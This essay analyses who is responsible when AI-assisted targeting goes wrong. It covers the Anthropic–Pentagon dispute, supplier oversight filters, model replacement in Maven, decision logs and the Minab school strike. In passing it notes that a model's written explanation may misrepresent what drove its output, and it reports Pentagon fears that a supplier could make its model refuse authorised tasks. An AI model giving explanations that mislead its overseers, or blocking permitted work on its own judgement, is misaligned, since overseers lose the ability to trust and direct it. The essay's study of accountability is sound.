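Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's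 chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that an elected government answers for how it fights, and that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It also feared losing a tool during one. According to the appeals judge Gregory Katsas, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered authorised. That fear makes sense for software that a supplier can update remotely. It would be a reason to buy from another supplier or insist on a frozen version of the model, but labelling the company a security risk goes well beyond either.

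Anthropic argues that it excluded only two uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the military already used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. According to Tillipman, the company says that its Pentagon contracts never included either excluded use. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the label affected only customers who used Claude directly in contracts with the department, and announced a legal challenge.

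The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive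 in three major cases since 2018.

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Hegseth first announcing the label. OpenAI says the deal prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Tillipman finds that the published wording ties these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets. An amendment of 2 March bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and she warns that this could fail to cover information about Americans found during another task.

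The Pentagon then made deals for classified systems with Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and several other companies, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. A source told the Miami Herald that one deal includes a promise to respect civil liberties and applicable law. The Intercept found an entirely redacted section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract, but found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI.

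Neither side in the dispute objected to the kind of use that killed the farm workers in the convoy example. An agent that ranks threats for a human to approve is neither a fully autonomous weapon nor a tool for spying on Americans, so both Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's would have allowed it.

### Usage terms when the supplier cannot see the use

In June 2026, an interviewer asked Amodei about the American strike on a school in Minab. According to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), he said he did not know what role Claude had played, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. The two statements are consistent. If the policies require only that a human decide, the company can conclude that a use complied without knowing what the model wrote, whether it was true or how long anyone spent checking it.

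When it signed the contract, a supplier in this position could foresee that officers would use the model to help choose targets, and it knew that it would be unable to see them do so. It is therefore answerable for selling the model on those terms, and it should be able to say what it did to make the model safe for uses it would never observe. It is not responsible for a strike in the way the approving officer is, because it did not take part in the decision or know about it.

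A model supplier could require the Pentagon to tell a few of the supplier's security-cleared staff when the model contributed to a serious error, without revealing the target. Drug companies similarly collect reports of side effects, though they cannot watch every patient take a pill. A supplier that never asked for such reports is partly responsible for not knowing about the errors. If it asked and the Pentagon refused, the Pentagon has to explain why, and the supplier has to explain why it sold the model anyway.

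OpenAI says it kept more visibility. Its models run only in the cloud, cleared employees take part, and the company can run its own software to check that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman thinks such controls may be the most meaningful protection available, because they can stop a prohibited use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years to resolve. The controls also add to the supplier's responsibility. If a filter wrongly blocks a request during a missile attack and people die, OpenAI will share responsibility for the deaths. It is unclear who would prevail if the filter blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

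Suppliers have a perverse incentive to see less of how their systems are used, because knowing less makes it easier to deny responsibility. Judging them by what they could reasonably have arranged to know would reduce that incentive.

### Replacing the model under the same platform

By September 2026, Maven had been using other companies' models instead of Claude for months. The map, databases and flight-time calculator presumably still worked as before, so most earlier tests of them remained useful, but tests of Claude's output did not apply to the new models. Emil Michael, the under secretary, told Vincent that the new models "each have different attributes depending on the mission", which is a good reason to test them separately for each mission.

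Even if the replacement is more accurate, more errors may get past reviewers. Suppose the old model made 20 serious errors in 1,000 entries, most of them invented vehicle owners. Reviewers learned to check ownership and caught 18, so two got through. The new model makes ten, but it usually gets owners right and confuses dates instead. If reviewers catch four, six get through.

A force could prevent much of this by testing every new model on a fixed set of past cases with known answers, using the same reviewers each time, before anyone relies on the model. That might take days or weeks, which is short compared with 180 days. No public evidence shows whether anyone did this for Maven. If nobody did, the officials who ordered the change are more at fault than the officers who used the new model through the same interface, particularly if nobody told those officers about the change. Michael's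 wish for several suppliers is still reasonable, but a force would have to repeat the tests for each one.

Simpson's argument needs the same precaution. A commander may rely on an authorisation only for what the institution authorised. If the certificate names the platform but not the model, she may not be able to tell that the authorisation has lapsed.

### Many hands and corporate bodies

The problem of many hands can look like a responsibility gap. Suppose everyone involved with a system assumed that someone else would catch a mistake about a van. The developer knew that its model sometimes invents the owners of vehicles, and the integrator hid empty fields to keep the screen tidy. The testing office tried the agent on missile launchers but not on civilian vehicles, an official brought the system's launch forward by a month, and the commander had eight minutes to decide.

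None of them alone would have killed the farm workers, but an inquiry does not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among them. If the integrator could have prevented the deaths by showing the empty field, and the testing office could have prevented them by testing the system on civilian vehicles, each is fully answerable for what it did, and the other's failure does not reduce its responsibility.

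The case is harder if every individual did a reasonable job but nobody had the task of following an empty field from the database to the commander's screen. The fault then lies in how the organisations divided the work. Simpson allows a corporate body, such as an army or a procurement agency, to be responsible, which makes sense here. An army can explain its procedures, compensate the families and change the rule, even though it cannot feel guilt or go to prison.

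Holding an institution responsible can also obscure the role of individuals. Filler calls AI a "moral car wash" when layers of computation let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision. He warns that senior leaders may plead a lack of knowledge or control, leaving junior personnel to be held accountable. A statement that "the Department takes responsibility" also obscures individual roles if nobody then says who divided the work, who knew that a check was missing and who could have funded one. An inquiry that finds an institution at fault should go on to ask those questions.

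### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person can accept the blame for a robot before anyone uses it. This may work better for the people who authorise a system than for the officer who launches it. A named official could sign a statement that a particular agent, running a particular model, is fit for listed tasks until a certain date. The signature would make her answerable, though not blameworthy if she had taken proper care, and would give her a strong reason to read the test results first.

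The official must be free to refuse approval. A colonel who has to sign for a tool within a week, with no budget for tests and a board above her that can waive them, would only be a convenient person to blame later. She should also be able to limit her approval, for instance to missile launchers, and anyone who overrules her should have to sign instead. Filler similarly writes that risk acceptance and operational shortcuts "must be attributable to identifiable actors".

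A company executive could also sign a statement of which military tasks the company had tested, which it had not, and which errors it already knew about. This statement would be more useful to a commander than a promise to support all lawful uses, and the company could make it without claiming any veto over operations.

Advance acceptance works badly for agents that staff build for themselves, because a senior official can't examine thousands of them. She can instead approve a class of tools, such as those that summarise supply reports, and forbid staff from using any others in preparing target lists without separate approval. An officer who builds an agent would then know whether someone else has agreed to answer for it.

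### What decision logs can trace

Assigning responsibility depends on finding out afterwards who did what. Filler argues that AI can help, because people's decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can keep detailed records of "the information considered and the options rejected". He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. In his view, a log provides evidence against a commander and does not excuse her.

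He gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for some kinds of information. If a tired planner drops a 4 a.m. attack from a list, he may leave no trace and may later forget it. Planning software can keep complete records that most human staffs do not. It can store the rejected plan, the rule that excluded it and the time of the rejection. It can also show that an agent opened twelve reports about the van but never opened the thirteenth, which recorded a harvest.

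Software logs are weaker evidence of why a decision was made than of what happened. A model's written explanation may omit what determined its answer, so it can mislead even when it is recorded exactly. A log also contains nothing about plans the model never generated, and a record that an officer opened a file for 20 seconds does not show what she understood. Investigators can question a captain about things he did not write down and compare his answers with those of his colleagues. With software, they have only what its designers chose to store and what they can learn by running it again.

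If an investigator in 2027 wants to know whether Claude would have ranked a site differently without a certain report, she needs to rerun the analysis using the version of Claude that Maven used at the time, along with the instructions, tools and other data. An order to remove a supplier's products can make that impossible unless someone preserves a working copy of the model. Any contract for a targeting tool should specify who keeps this copy, for how long, and who may use it.

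Logs are also most complete for the people with the least power. The software can record to the second when a captain approved the strike on the van, but it will not record the conversation in which a general doubled the number of targets per shift, or the meeting at which a board waived a test. Filler asks for tamper-resistant records that trace every lethal outcome to a human authorisation. To trace an outcome to the right people, the file on a strike has to include the captain's approval, the test results, the waivers, the staffing decisions and the name of whoever approved the change of model.

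## The Minab school strike as a test of the competing accounts

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As in the van example, staff relied on a false description of a civilian object, software helped them work through the targets, and humans approved the attack. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so much of what outsiders know about the decisions comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

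### The building and its database entry

In satellite images from 2013, the school building is in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence divided the two and the school had its own entrance. The watchtowers had also gone, and the school had blue and pink walls and a sports field on its asphalt, according to Just Security. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that anyone could have found the school online. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 in which people stand in front of the walled-off school. Next door, the IRGC had recently added gates and probably two guard posts.

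The American target database still listed the school as part of the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs this database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. US senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. He asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

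The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and should have shown that the school was separate. Old imagery would then be only part of the explanation, and reviewers must also have looked at it too quickly or treated the previous validation as proof that the entry was right.

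### The warnings and the approval

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had received warnings about the target list and bypassed them. Three sources said the warnings were that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relays. Two of them said commanders went ahead for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

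*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an account of the CNN report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them. But Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had time to update only the most urgent entries, mainly missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were not updated.

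Normally there would have been another chance to catch the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that a base like this one would be on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can use image-comparison software to look for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

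It is also unclear whether Central Command requested vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that a commander would not skip it on the first day of a new campaign. No public account names the officer who approved the target or establishes whether that officer saw the warnings.

### The missiles and the dead

The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which US Navy ships fire at fixed coordinates. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the school was one of several buildings hit. Just Security describes three strikes on the school, while Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, describes at least two.

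A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first strike, staff moved pupils into the prayer room and the principal phoned their parents, and that the second missile then hit that room. If there was time for phone calls, an investigator should ask whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. But a teacher who survived put the gap between the strikes at less than a minute, in which case the second missile was almost certainly in the air when the first one hit.

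Iranian state media initially reported 182 deaths, 168 children and 14 adults, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. Other early reports gave 168 as the total for children and adults together, so the figure of 182 may come from mistaking that total for the number of children. In April, Minab's prosecutor reduced the official toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school.

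Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and counts at least 95 wounded. The Airwars and prosecutor's figures are nearly the same, and they are more reliable than the early ones because they come from lists of names.

### What part AI played

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple web search could have revealed the school. He may be right about what AI could do, but the US military was already using Maven when it struck the school.

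In July, CNN put more of the blame on commanders and the pace they demanded. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials familiar with the inquiry had described a chain of failures. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

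These accounts could all be true. Suppose Maven took the entry from the DIA's database and put the site on a list of recommended targets. The original error would be human, as Albergotti's sources said, and commanders could still have ignored the warnings. Palantir could say that its software had correctly processed a false entry. If the people using the software relied on it too heavily, that would be their failure. Just Security had already suggested that AI might have passed on the old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence".

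The accounts do not establish how much difference Maven's recommendation made. It may have made little, because the military had been revalidating the site for years and planners might have attacked it on the first day anyway. The recommendation would have mattered much more if it moved a low-priority site onto the first day's list, or if Maven displayed the entry without the database's warning. Investigators could probably find out from the software's logs, if someone has kept them.

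No public evidence establishes that a language model had any role in this strike. Reports conflict on what Claude did in the Iran campaign, and they are not specific to Minab. Air Force Times reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. The error could also have persisted without a language model, since Claude entered Maven five years after the analyst's note. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not show what information that person had read.

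### The inquiry and the legal assessment

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, and a video shows one hitting the base next door the same day. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

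The military seems to have known more than that early on. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings of a separate inquiry in April (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and does not appear to have done so by early December.

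Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the last stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. They accused the Pentagon of "damage control" and said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that it was slow because the failures went back years. That history may explain the delay, but it does not explain why commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

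In September, an investigative mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and had committed a war crime. The mission reached the same conclusion about an attack on a sports facility, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the mission's description of the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that harmed civilians, and reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

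Just Security did not find a war crime because nobody in the chain seems to have meant to hit a school. The charge of an indiscriminate attack does not require that intent, since an attack can be indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective. But "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Under Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attackers know that it will cause excessive civilian losses, and a prosecutor would have to prove that particular people knew this.

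A breach of the duty to take precautions is easier to show. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that by using outdated intelligence, the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. The base was a fixed site, the school was visible in commercial images, and Just Security notes that US forces had access to the area. Just Security also describes a possible legal defence for individuals, which is that a lawyer who reviewed the target using the DIA's entry would not have discovered the mistake.

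The bypassed warnings strengthen the case against the commanders who received them. According to Just Security, they were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' actions without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the classification. The warnings CNN describes concerned the age of the entries and did not mention a school. A commander who ignored them may have been reckless, but may not have known that the target was civilian. A charge of dereliction of duty looks more realistic if staff had to update each entry before using it. The defence would then ask whether a senior commander had the authority to waive that requirement.

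### What each account implies

In Himmelreich's example, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol does not control which target it attacks. At Minab, people chose the coordinates and the bombing depended on the order, so the officer who approved the target had robust tracking control over the bombing. That officer could plead ignorance but not a lack of control. In this respect, the strike is simpler than the cases that made Sparrow worry about a responsibility gap.

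The idea of controlling a risk is more useful for judging the commanders who set the warnings aside. They accepted the combined risk of all the old entries on the list, like the authorities who approve every launch of the radar weapon. They therefore have more to explain than an officer who approved only this target.

On Himmelreich's account, those commanders are answerable for the risk. Tracing also connects them to the deaths, because they chose to use old entries and could foresee what might follow. American forces had made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The commanders resemble a driver with epilepsy who drives just after her doctor has told her not to. The connection is weaker for officials who failed to link the databases years earlier. They could foresee that a wrong entry might lead to a wrong strike,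 but they did not choose this target or decide to attack without checking it.

Smith's theory of culpable ignorance provides the strongest grounds for blame. If CNN's sources are right, ignoring the warnings was a "benighting act", since checking the entry would probably have revealed the school. The commanders' excuse is that they were short of time. It was sensible for analysts to check missile launchers and aircraft first, but that is a reason to leave the unchecked sites for later rather than attack them. The United States also chose the day the war began, so its leaders created much of the time pressure themselves.

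A commander might answer that Iranian boats could leave the base and attack American ships if US forces waited. This would be a serious reason to hit the docks early, but a recent photograph of the rest of the compound would have been enough to question the school building as a target.

People further down the chain have better excuses. The crew that fired the Tomahawks had no obvious reason to doubt the coordinates, and the approving officer may never have seen the warnings. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 noticed what others missed, and it would be unfair to blame them for the broken link between two systems. An inquiry should still ask whether the analyst could have corrected the entry directly.

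Simpson would shift responsibility to the institution that authorised the system, and much of what is known about the Minab strike supports him. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had known for years that its target database was deficient, and that Hegseth had drastically reduced an office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. But Simpson excuses commanders only if they use a system as the institution directed. If they were told to update a database entry before using it and ignored that instruction, the excuse does not cover them. They and the officials responsible for the databases can both be fully answerable, because either group could probably have prevented the deaths.

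It is very hard to believe that there is a true responsibility gap here. Even if Maven recommended the site, several people could have carried out their duties to update the entry, pass on the note or heed the warnings. Someone who believes in such gaps could still point to the ranking. If Maven moved the site onto the first day's list, no officer made that judgement, and nobody can explain it as a planner could. But the school would have been an unlawful target on any day of the war, so the main thing to explain is why the database listed it as a military site.

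On all four accounts, therefore, people failed to do what they should have done, but the accounts differ over who is to blame and for what. Himmelreich would ask the commanders to justify a risk, while under tracing they would be responsible for 156 or 157 deaths. On Smith's analysis, blame falls on those who had the warnings, and on Simpson's it falls on those who built and ran a bad system. An inquiry could accept parts of all four, but it would need to find out who saw which warning and who had the power to delay the strike.

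The families in Minab may feel that nobody is responsible, because no American official has accepted blame or explained the decision to them. But some people could answer for the strike, and the government could let them do so at any time by publishing the inquiry.

### If a language model had dropped the warning

In a hypothetical version of the Minab strike, a language model reduces the 40-page target file to one paragraph. The file includes the warning that staff must update the entry before use, but the paragraph leaves it out and describes a validated IRGC naval facility. The commander reads the paragraph and approves the strike.

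She would have a much better excuse than the commanders in CNN's account, because she did not set aside a warning. She would be more like a duty officer who receives a report in the standard format. She would still be to blame if she knew that the summaries sometimes omitted warnings, or if her orders required her to check the date of the evidence. Control is not the problem in this version either, since the missiles would still hit the building she ordered them to hit.

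As with the agent's paragraph about the van, the language model cannot answer for the omission, though a captain could have. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether the people who put the model there can be blamed, and in this case they easily could be. Ordinary software could copy the warning and the date of the last image from the database and display both above the summary, however the model worded it. Anyone who designs a tool for target files should foresee that a summary may omit something important, so leaving out such a simple safeguard would be negligent. If the designers had asked for the safeguard and an official had refused it to save time, the official would be to blame.

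The 2019 note is a harder case. Suppose it had reached the file as an analyst's comment on page 31, such as "possible playground, check use". No designer could have made a separate field for every such remark. Testers might have found that the model dropped a crucial remark in two of 1,000 old files, while human staff did so in five. Officials would then have had good reason to approve the tool. If the model then dropped the note about the school, and nobody had time to read all 40 pages, perhaps no one would deserve blame.

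This would be a real gap in blame, of the kind Simpson and Müller accept, even though a human had approved the strike. The officials would still be answerable, and they could show the families the test results as justification. If nobody had run the test, they would not have that justification.

In this version, the investigator could find the omission within minutes by comparing the file with the summary, if someone had saved both. In the actual case, journalists took until June or July to report that an analyst's note had existed.

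The same technology could also have prevented the strike. A model with access to both intelligence tools might have found the note. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military entries automatically with public services such as Google Maps. That check would have been easy for this school, which had its own website.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI this way is a reasonable response to the part of the failure that involved old data. Software can compare thousands of sites with recent images without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It will be a much better check if it uses those images and public sources, because a program that draws on the DIA's database would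 find the same false entry again.

In CNN's account, the databases already contained warnings and commanders bypassed them, a problem that better detection does not solve. Suppose a new program examines 4,000 entries, 20 of which are for sites that have become civilian, and flags 400, including 18 of the 20. At half an hour per flag, checking them takes 200 hours, or a full working day for 25 analysts. Only about one flag in 22 marks a real mistake, so a commander in a hurry may again decide that the warnings are not worth the delay. Staff may also trust the remaining 3,600 entries more than before, although two of them are still wrong.

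A stricter rule would help. The software could keep any flagged or outdated entry off the strike list until an analyst has examined it or a named commander has signed a statement accepting the risk and giving a reason. A commander could still act quickly against a launcher about to fire, but nobody could set aside hundreds of warnings at once without leaving a record, so an investigator would know whom to ask.

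There is also little evidence that adding AI to targeting has protected civilians so far. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Project Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not prove that AI caused the increase, because forces may have carried out more strikes or fought in more crowded places. Outsiders could judge the new checks only if Central Command published how many wrong entries the checks catch, how many they miss and how often commanders override them.

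Producing those figures would require staff to investigate civilian deaths, and the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm has an uncertain future. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told ProPublica that the department is violating laws and policies that came out of earlier wars. Central Command may have fixed the faults that led to the Minab strike, but Congress and the families cannot compare the changes with what went wrong until the inquiry is published.
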